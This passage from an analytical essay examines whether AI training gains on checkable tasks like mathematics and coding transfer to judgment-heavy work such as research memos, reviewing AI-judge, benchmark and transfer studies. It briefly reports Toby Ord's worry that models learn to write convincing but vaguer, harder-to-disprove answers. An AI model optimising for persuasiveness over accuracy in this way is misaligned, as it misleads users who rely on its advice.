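The evidence is weaker for the kind of judging this argument depends on. The self-preference study used questions with definite answers so that the researchers could tell when the judge was right. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small AI judges, and the top ones scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on three sets of safety judgments and found that general capability didn't consistently predict which models judged well. Safety labels depend on what people count as unsafe, and a very capable model can still disagree with them.

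Some of what people value may also be impossible to put into a rubric. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or a magazine picked a story. They tried to predict these judgments with programs, then with programs and written criteria together, and finally with a language model trained on the texts and judgments. Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Peer review is the closest of these to the memo, since reviewers also judge research whose importance is not yet known.

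This limits rubric graders more than it limits AI judges as a whole. The trained model that detected what the criteria missed had only eight billion parameters, so a lab could train judges on records of human choices instead of relying on written standards. But a judge trained on past funding decisions would learn to predict which proposals funders liked, and funders can be wrong. Separate experiments are needed to test whether using such judges to train other models works.

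### Anthropic's measurements

In mid-2026, Anthropic published its own evidence that judgment is improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is speeding up AI development and could eventually build its own successors. The company writes that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The measurements themselves vary in how close they come to judgment:

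| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result | How it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) | Timing, with fixed correctness checks |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude judge |
| Quality of Claude's code | Worse than human code (late 2025) | About equal (mid-2026) | Staff opinion, not unanimous |
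| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) | A Claude judge that saw how the session ended |

The open-ended tasks resemble the memo less than their name suggests. Anthropic calls a problem open-ended when the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The problem was vague at the start, but Claude could check the result by running a test. A rise from 26% to 76% on tasks like this is impressive, but it would also be expected if gains were concentrated in easily verified domains.

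The next-step test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The rise in scores from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress, because every model faced the same moments. But a score of 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because the test used only moments when they had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By those figures, the model would do better than a researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were unproductive detours.

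Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals, and says it's unclear whether current training methods can close that gap. It gives two reasons not to count on the gap lasting. AI systems may learn research taste the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. And AI research may not need much taste, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

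### Ord's doubts, and where the curves might level off

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is less sure that research can do without taste. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that AI's ability to drive its own improvement largely depends on whether progress comes from small improvements or from rare creative ideas. Current models may manage the small improvements, but Ord thought they hadn't yet shown they could produce ideas on the scale of connectionism, the approach behind today's neural networks.

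Mathematics involves choosing problems as well as solving them, because there are infinitely many true statements and someone has to decide which ones are interesting. For example, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry before Claude Shannon invented information theory. AI proofs of famous conjectures, however difficult, don't show that AI can choose good problems, because people had already chosen those conjectures.

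Ord also worries that models learn to write answers their users find convincing. As models get better at avoiding mistakes that users can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. This would affect memos more than proofs. A research director who finds this year's memos more persuasive than last year's can't tell from that alone whether the advice has improved. Anthropic's next-step test partly avoids the problem because its judge knew how each session turned out.

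Even if judgment has risen in step with coding so far, it might level off sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that its trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, and that more computing power and data may never produce the judgment of a great researcher. Early measurements would give little sign of this. Suppose two skills start at 1 on some scale and initially double at the same rate, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 60. If both follow ordinary S-curves, they reach 7.5 and 7.2 after three of those initial doubling times, and 91 and 57 after ten. Anthropic says it has not yet seen its curves bend, and until they do, they can't show where either skill will level off.

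### One dimension, two readings

The Epoch AI index used in the previous section gives broader evidence that abilities rise together. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, which is a reasonable summary because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Across pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. Across pairs from different categories, the median was 0.68, nearly as high.

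Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much. The best one captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The weights were 0.28 for a mock mathematics contest and 0.27 for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations.

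Both results probably overstate how closely the abilities are linked. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any benchmark, so a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Most models were also tested on only some of the benchmarks. For the component analysis, Epoch filled the gaps using scores from similar models, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

Epoch gives two explanations for the common dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a lab that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so labs work on them at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

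The second component of Epoch's analysis slightly favours the contingent world. It was only borderline significant, but it separated Claude models from the rest. They were good at long computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's focus on coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found that Claude's advantage in software had persisted while its shortfall in mathematics might be shrinking. General ability may have been catching up, or Anthropic may have started working harder on mathematics.

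In the deep world, memos get better whatever the lab trains on, but in the contingent world they get better only if the lab works on memos or something close to them. That work requires a way to score them, which is the problem the case for concentration started from.

### What a factor built from checkable benchmarks can show

Epoch's result may not extend to judgment-heavy work, because nearly all the benchmarks with large weights are easy to check, like most popular benchmarks. They can show that scores in physics, coding and mathematics rise together, but the data don't include tasks such as writing memos. Scores on checkable tasks can also be a poor guide to other work. When Yin and colleagues trained models in different ways, runs with nearly identical accuracy on checkable tasks scored from 29.9 to 61.2 on a benchmark of open-ended answers.

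The best reply is that a question can have an answer key and still call for judgment. Someone could show a model the original proposals for several projects that a funder backed ten years ago and ask which project achieved the most. The model would need the kind of judgment the research director needs, but a grader could check its answer against the historical record. If scores on tests like this rose in line with Epoch's index, it would be much harder to argue that the index tracks only checkable skills. The test would have to use projects whose outcomes the model hadn't read about and be unlike anything labs had trained on. Epoch proposes a similar test using unusual benchmarks, but points out that outsiders don't know which benchmarks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

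## The case that other factors matter more than checkability

Both cases so far divide tasks by whether a program can grade them, but models also fail at tasks that a program could grade easily. In an April 2026 talk, Karpathy described someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Leading models that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code might recommend walking because it's close, though the only sensible answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

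AI capability is also uneven within subjects. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave an example in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. By 2024, AI could solve geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in seconds, but it missed a gold medal that year because the exam happened to contain two combinatorics problems. Judges mark both kinds of proof to the same standard, but Sanderson thinks geometry can be solved by brute force, while combinatorics problems are more like puzzles.

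People who hold this third view accept that a reliable score helps, but they think progress in a domain depends more on how many resources a model needs to repeat an attempt, or on what labs choose to train it on.

### Grindability

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that a task must be *grindable* as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can make huge numbers of parallel attempts from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way to the same action. Coding meets this condition because a developer can package a program that lacks a feature in a container with everything it needs to run, then give identical copies to a thousand agents.

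Reinforcement learning needs many attempts because the model learns so little from each one. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token (a word or part of a word). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that on a checkable task, the model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information, which is whether it passed or failed. If it passes only one time in twenty, the average falls to about 0.29 bits per attempt, because the result is nearly always the same.

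The identical starting point also matters. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, which is fair only if every attempt is at the same problem. Suppose the task is to make a profit by trading shares for one day. A program can read the result from the account that evening, but market conditions differ from day to day. When the whole market rises, almost any purchase makes money, so training would strengthen whatever the model happened to do that day. If a thousand copies could trade on the same day without affecting one another, subtracting the group average would remove the effect of the general rise and leave the effect of their decisions.

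Patel's other examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. These are weaker evidence that grindability is a separate factor, because the results arrive so late that the tasks are also hard to check.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar constraint. An agent that books travel has to encounter real failures to learn from them, so its developers must wait for the data and find customers willing to tolerate its mistakes.

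Grindability adds little to Karpathy's 2025 version of the checkability view, because two of his conditions already required that a model be able to start again and make many attempts. It poses a bigger challenge to verifier's law, because Wei's five properties describe how easily someone can check an answer and leave out the resources needed to produce one.

Patel also doubts that stricter checking explains the rapid progress in mathematics. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The reasoning OpenAI released contained no Lean. Sanderson added that Google DeepMind's first olympiad system worked in Lean, while its successor a year later worked in ordinary language. He still sees a use for Lean, because an AI could extend a library of checked proofs for years without a person reviewing each step.

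### Computer use as a test case

*Computer use* means operating ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A program can often check the outcome, such as whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted. If checkability were enough for rapid progress, models should have improved at computer use about as fast as at coding. As of June 2026, Patel judged that they had improved much more slowly, though he gave no figures.

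His explanation is that online shops detect and block bots, so a lab can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout. Suppose an order takes five minutes and a shop allows ten agents at a time. Five million attempts, about as many as R1-Zero made in training, would take nearly five years. A thousand agents working on private copies of the shop could finish them in about two and a half weeks.

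Labs can build copies of common sites and applications, such as Gmail and Slack, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. He expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write accurate copies themselves.

Patel mentions two other possible causes of the slow progress in computer use. Pre-training data contains much less high-quality visual material than text, and video quickly fills the context window, the amount of material a model can process at once. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either cause could slow progress even if every website were easy to copy, so slow progress alone doesn't establish that a lack of grindability is the cause.

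Grindability would also matter less if models could learn from fewer attempts. Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the predictions it would have made with a whole work session in its context. The method needs no verifier, but it works only if the model learned the right things during the session. More speculatively, a model could build its own simulation of a job and practise in it. EfficientZero, which plays Atari games, does something similar, playing dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after each had two hours with an unfamiliar game. But an Atari game is much easier to simulate than a company or an election.

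### What labs choose to train

In the April talk, Karpathy revised his earlier account and attributed models' uneven ability to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Labs decide which training environments to build and which data to include, and they put more effort into code partly because it is worth more to customers.

Karpathy's main example is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and some people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy said the model improved far more than it otherwise would have because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data to its pre-training. He said he thought this information was public.

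If Karpathy is right, checkability and grindability don't easily explain why the model got better at chess. A program can tell who won a game, and a computer can play millions of games in parallel, but both were already true when GPT-3.5 was weak at chess. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a change in the text the model learned to predict, and that kind of learning needs no verifier.

Karpathy applies the same reasoning to taste. He finds that models write working code that is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he tried to get them to keep simplifying a small program for training language models, they couldn't. He guesses that labs' reinforcement learning includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one, and thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of AI judges.

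Karpathy published the transcript with a summary, written by a language model, that turns the idea into a rough formula in which a spike in ability roughly equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody can calculate this, because the factors have no units. They also overlap, since economic value is one reason labs pay attention to a task. But multiplying them implies that a task scoring near zero on any factor won't produce a spike. Checkability would then still be necessary, which fits poorly with Karpathy's view that models improved at chess through pre-training data.

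Some apparent unevenness is a difference between products. In another April 2026 post, quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbled very simple questions, with its Codex model, which could spend an hour restructuring a codebase. Willison noted that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of where OpenAI had invested than of which abilities are hard for a single model.

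This account is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Its proponents can attribute any success to the lab having trained on the task and any failure to neglect. Outsiders rarely know what went into training, so they can't easily disprove either explanation. The attention labs give a task also depends partly on checkability, because they have more reason to work on tasks where their methods succeed. To separate the effects of attention and checkability, someone would have to find easily checked tasks that labs had neglected and see whether models were bad at them.

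### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that come close to this. They are easy for people, and a grader can mark the answers objectively. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

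The researchers began with failures that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if failing it would look absurd in a model that can do advanced work. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that gets 97% of answers right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors fell at random. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%.

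Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture can misread it again when it checks.

These results count against the claim that checkability is sufficient. A program can instantly compare a model's count of mugs with the right one. The questions are also grindable, since a thousand copies of a model can all look at the same picture. The best models have at least some of the ability, because each of the top five got at least one answer right in every family. Reinforcement learning is good at making occasional successes more frequent, so labs could probably raise these scores by training on such questions, which fits Karpathy's explanation.

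But the researchers selected for failures, so the exam doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use, and a score of 96% to 98% is strong. A defender of verifier's law could also reply that Wei predicted AI would solve such tasks eventually, and that this exam may soon be solved. Karpathy notes that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" until labs patched the problem.

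*HumanSightBench* (2026) found a much larger gap. It has 2,876 questions about images, each with a unique answer and confirmed to be solvable by people. The strongest of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three tries. It failed every time on the rest, which gives reinforcement learning little to strengthen on those questions. Better visual data in pre-training might help more, as Patel's remark about computer use suggests. The benchmark doesn't establish the cause, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the image or made a mistake afterwards.

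Checking answers to visual questions also takes work, since someone has to look at each photograph and record the correct answer. Developers can avoid this work by having a program draw the scene, because the correct answer, such as the number of mugs, is then already in the program's data. Models trained on drawings might still do poorly on photographs.

The visual results also weaken the argument from computer use. Agents often work from images of the screen, so poor vision would slow them down on a perfect copy of a website as well as on the real one.

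### Where the predictions differ

The table shows how fast models would improve at four kinds of task under each theory. The last column is for the previous section's view that gains spread widely.

| Kind of task | Checkability decides | Grindability is also needed | Lab attention and data decide | Gains spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and grindable: the contest problem, counting mugs | Fast | Fast | Fast for the contest problem, slow for the mugs until labs work on them | Fast |
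| Checkable but not grindable: ordering from a live website, a day's trading | Fast | Slow | Fast where labs collect data or build copies | Fast |
| Grindable but not checkable: the memo, proposing an interesting conjecture | Slow | Slow | Fast if labs find good data or train on judges' scores | Fast |
| Neither: building a business, winning an election | Slow | Slow | Slow unless labs find useful records | Fairly fast |

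The memo belongs in the third row because a model can write a thousand drafts from the same files, even though the funded project takes two years. Patel suggests that writing might also lag behind code because a program can work even if its code is ugly, whereas the reader of a memo reads the sentences themselves. That would make writing harder to improve even with a fairly good judge.

Checkability and grindability lead to different predictions only for the second row. If progress in computer use speeds up once labs have good copies of websites, that will favour grindability over checkability alone. Lab attention could still explain the speedup, because a lab that pays for thousands of copies is also focusing on computer use. A fairer test would compare two sets of checkable computer tasks that received similar investment, one on sites the lab could copy and one on sites it could not.

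The attention theory differs from both of them within the first row, where the contest problem and the mugs are about equally easy to check and repeat. The visual benchmarks support attention and data as the explanation there. In the third and fourth rows, the main disagreement is with people who expect gains to spread, who predict better memos and business decisions even if labs never train on either.

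## How far training on checkable tasks carries over

The direct way to test whether gains spread is to train a model on one kind of task and measure it on another. Most such comparisons change both the prompts and the source of the reward. A model trained on mathematics gets mathematical prompts and a verifier, while a model trained on conversation gets chat prompts and a reward model. If the second model converses better, either difference could be the reason.

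### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had only been pre-trained. Every run used the same optimiser and 5,000 prompts. The model went through the prompts 15 times, making about 61,000 attempts in roughly three hours on eight graphics processors.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, short-answer questions from many fields (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests with no reference answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or an eight-billion-parameter reward model that scored responses without an answer key.

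Two of the tests, MATH500 (500 competition math problems) and HumanEval (programming problems), have clear right answers. For conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers for comparison and adjusts the win rate for length, while Arena-Hard uses those of an early GPT-4. All scores are percentages.

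| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

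The choice of training made little difference on checkable tasks. Chat training came within 0.6 points of mathematics training on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Training on the mathematics prompts, which contained almost no programming, raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 24 points. Training with the verifier had a small advantage on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on the AIME contests against 11.7% for chat training.

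Large gains in conversation, by contrast, required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, perhaps because correct solutions to a contest problem differ little in quality. The same change added 12.7 points on the questions from many fields, and switching from those questions to chat prompts added another 13.4.

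Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model can replace a verifier because it already recognises some correct reasoning. The model being trained may also have acquired most of its mathematical ability in pre-training, so that a little reinforcement learning was enough to bring it out. Its MATH500 score had already reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more updates.

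Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, so the gains did not come only from tidier answers. The type of training also mattered, since a copy of the model trained to imitate 5,000 worked solutions dropped to 65.8.

If short training mostly brings out existing ability, this experiment is a weak guide to the effects of much longer training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made more than 80 times as many attempts, and the verifier's advantage on AIME might grow over a run of that length.

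### Combining the two kinds of training

Yin and colleagues tried several ways of training on both checkable questions and chat prompts. Training on an equal mix of mathematics and chat, with the reward model scoring both, gave 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Scoring the mathematics half with the verifier instead raised MATH500 to 81.0 but lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 46.5, and barely changed Arena-Hard. A mix of chat and verified questions from many fields did slightly worse than the verified mathematics mix, with 77.6 on MATH500 and 43.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

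They also trained models in two stages, which doubled the amount of training. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500, the best of the four-billion-parameter runs. That model scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2 and left Arena-Hard roughly unchanged. Training on many-field questions after chat lowered AlpacaEval 2 only slightly, to 60.4.

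The team trained only one configuration twice, and the two copies differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so small differences between these runs mean little. The main result is too large for that variation to explain. Adding chat prompts reduced performance in mathematics little, if at all, and improved it a lot in conversation.

Training with verifiers did much to strengthen models' habit of reasoning at length, and developers can also reward that habit on chat prompts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models against a reward model and compared those that reasoned before answering with those that didn't. The reasoning models scored 1.5 to 4 points higher on average, so the habit helps modestly in conversation.

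### Whether the judges share the reward model's tastes

A model trained against a reward model learns to write answers with traits that the reward model scores highly. If the benchmark's AI judge scores the same traits highly, the model will win more comparisons even if its answers are no more useful. Yin and colleagues ran some checks for this.

They repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models. The resulting models scored 54.0 and 53.5 on AlpacaEval 2, still far above the best verifier run's 35.1, and scored slightly higher than the original run on Arena-Hard. The result therefore doesn't depend on a large reward model. These runs are weak evidence about taste, though, because all three reward models belong to one family and were trained on the same preference data.

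A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores than the first, an Alibaba model. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave the mathematics-trained model 8.9 and the chat-trained model 21.9. The lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, but the chat-trained model still won more than twice as often.

Length and formatting explain little of the difference. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a median of 729 tokens compared with about 440 after verifier training. But on Arena-Hard, a statistical correction for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained model's score from 79.4 to 77.0 and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2 to 62.8. The correction doesn't account for a confident tone, which reward models and AI judges both tend to favour.

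Different AI judges prefer the chat-trained model, but the study had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers were more helpful. Even if they were, a model can learn to suggest hotels in Hong Kong pleasantly and clearly without getting any better at expert judgments, such as deciding which research project to fund.

### What the starting model could already do

Training on mathematics alone raised a model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, but much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the starting model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A model that finishes more of its answers will win more comparisons even if its advice is no better.

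Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already learned to follow instructions. Here the verifier runs barely moved conversation. A useful way to compare the starting models is to divide the gain from mathematics with a verifier by the gain from training on chat directly:

| Starting model | Benchmark | Gain from mathematics | Gain from chat | Share |
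|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 37.7 | 52.9 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.4 | 49.4 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 39.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 1.2 | 19.9 | 6% |

The Llama figures are probably more relevant to future progress, because today's leading models can already hold a conversation. But the figures come from one small model that learned little mathematics (its MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points), so there wasn't much to transfer.

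### Two studies of mathematics with opposite results

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics and found that many were no better at anything else. The training method best predicted whether the gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by *supervised fine-tuning* (imitating written solutions) often lost them.

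They then ran a controlled comparison, training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems with either reinforcement learning or imitation of a larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH500 from 60.4 to 87.8 and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 29.7 to 40.6. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, rose from 69.2 to 70.0. Imitation also improved mathematics, but it lowered LiveCodeBench to 21.9 and IFEval to 42.3.

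Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than imitation training because it changes the model less. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning departed from the starting model's preferred wording at 14 tokens, while the imitation-trained model did so at 158. The latter's changes included a "Hmm" and a string of "Wait"s, which would be more typical of working through a contest problem.

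To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues use an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3, but it would be about 5 without one benchmark, CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. The score on CoQA rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182% because the starting score was so low. The other three benchmarks gained between 1% and 14%.

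An answer key or a program can score all the tasks in this group too, so the study measures transfer from one kind of checkable task to another, and doesn't measure transfer to tasks like the memo.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same starting model on almost the same problems and got less encouraging results. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose again, from 29.4 to 35.3, but its IFEval score fell from 66.2 to 59.6. Its score on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, fell from 35.8 to 29.1, where Huan and colleagues had seen a rise of 5 points. When they repeated the training on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, Gemma's coding hardly changed, and its score on a tool-use test rose by 9.3 points, while Qwen's fell by 8.2.

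The two Qwen runs weren't identical, since Cheng and colleagues' model reached only 33.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, against 55.7% in the earlier study. But part of the disagreement comes from measurement. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Huan and colleagues recorded a rise from 10.7 to 65.4, and Cheng and colleagues recorded one from 54.3 to 66.1. The final scores are close, but the starting scores are far apart, even though both studies started from the same model. A base model, meaning one straight from pre-training, often fails to put its answer where the scoring program can read it, so the prompt and the scoring rules can turn a gain of 12 points into one of 55. This problem affects every study here that starts from a base model.

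### Why the same training can help one task and hurt another

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model of reinforcement learning in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics strengthens the strategies that work in mathematics and leaves the AI's relative preferences among them unchanged. Under idealised assumptions, the chance of picking a suitable strategy for a new task becomes

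P(suitable) = p(favoured and suitable) / p(favoured),

where p is the starting model's probability of choosing a strategy and "favoured" means that training strengthened it.

Suppose a model has three ways to begin the memo. It scores each project against fixed criteria 50% of the time, looks for similar past projects 30% of the time, and asks what the director is trying to achieve 20% of the time. Suppose mathematics training then removes the third approach and keeps the first two in the same proportion. The chance of a good start rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) if the memo requires looking at past projects, but falls from 20% to zero if it requires questioning the aim. Real training wouldn't reach exactly zero, but it can similarly make an approach less likely even though nobody trained the model to avoid it.

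There is some evidence for this narrowing. On 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding, the model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before training and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the starting model. None of these questions was open-ended, so applying the result to memos is a guess.

### Whether broader training transfers better

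Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects transfer to grow as labs extend reinforcement learning to more kinds of task. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *General-Reasoner*. They collected about 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers from fields including physics, finance and the social sciences, and trained a small language model to check answers against the key. They compared training on the full set with training on its mathematics questions alone.

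| Model size and benchmark | Before training | Mathematics only | All fields | Share of gain from mathematics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 82% |
| 14 billion, MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 86% |
| 7 billion, SuperGPQA | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 41% |
| 14 billion, SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 | 56% |

On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that includes law, history and philosophy, training on mathematics alone produced most of the improvement that broad training did. On SuperGPQA, which asks graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, it produced about half. Broad training therefore added more where the questions were more specialised.

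That transfer is strong, but it extends only to questions with answer keys. Yin and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter General-Reasoner model on conversation, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Their own model, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, scored 29.9. Training with a verifier on more subjects barely improved conversation. Amodei may mean a wider range of activities rather than subjects, which this comparison doesn't test.

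Other studies suggest that transfer depends heavily on what the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covered six checkable domains. Performance on mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, improved when the model trained on other domains. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed their own training data. This fits the view that data and attention from labs matter more than checkability, since all six domains had a reliable reward.

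How far training carries over also depends on its subject. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training on mathematics alone carried over much better than training on code alone, which gave the best coding scores but worse results in mathematics and science. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on only legal data unexpectedly improved general reasoning.

More training may also make transfer worse. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained on mathematics gained 1.74 points in mathematics after 100 steps and lost 0.31 points in other domains. The gap between the two kept widening until about the end of the first pass through the data, at 600 steps. If the same happens at the scale of leading labs, short experiments overestimate transfer, but it may not, because those labs train on many domains at once.

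### Larger models and professional tasks

Most of the numbers so far come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. In 2026, Surge AI published several experiments on much larger models. Surge built the training tasks itself, so it has an interest in showing that they teach general skills.

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

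A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes the improvement in software engineering to working habits such as choosing the right next step, keeping track of what the model has learned, remembering the larger aim and checking the result. The share of programming runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The paper treats the link between these habits and the long office tasks as a hypothesis.

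Remembering the larger aim would help with the memo, but this is again transfer between checkable tasks. A program graded every office task by inspecting the final files, and tests graded the coding. The transfer may not even be due to reinforcement learning, because the model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a different model and the team didn't measure the two stages separately.

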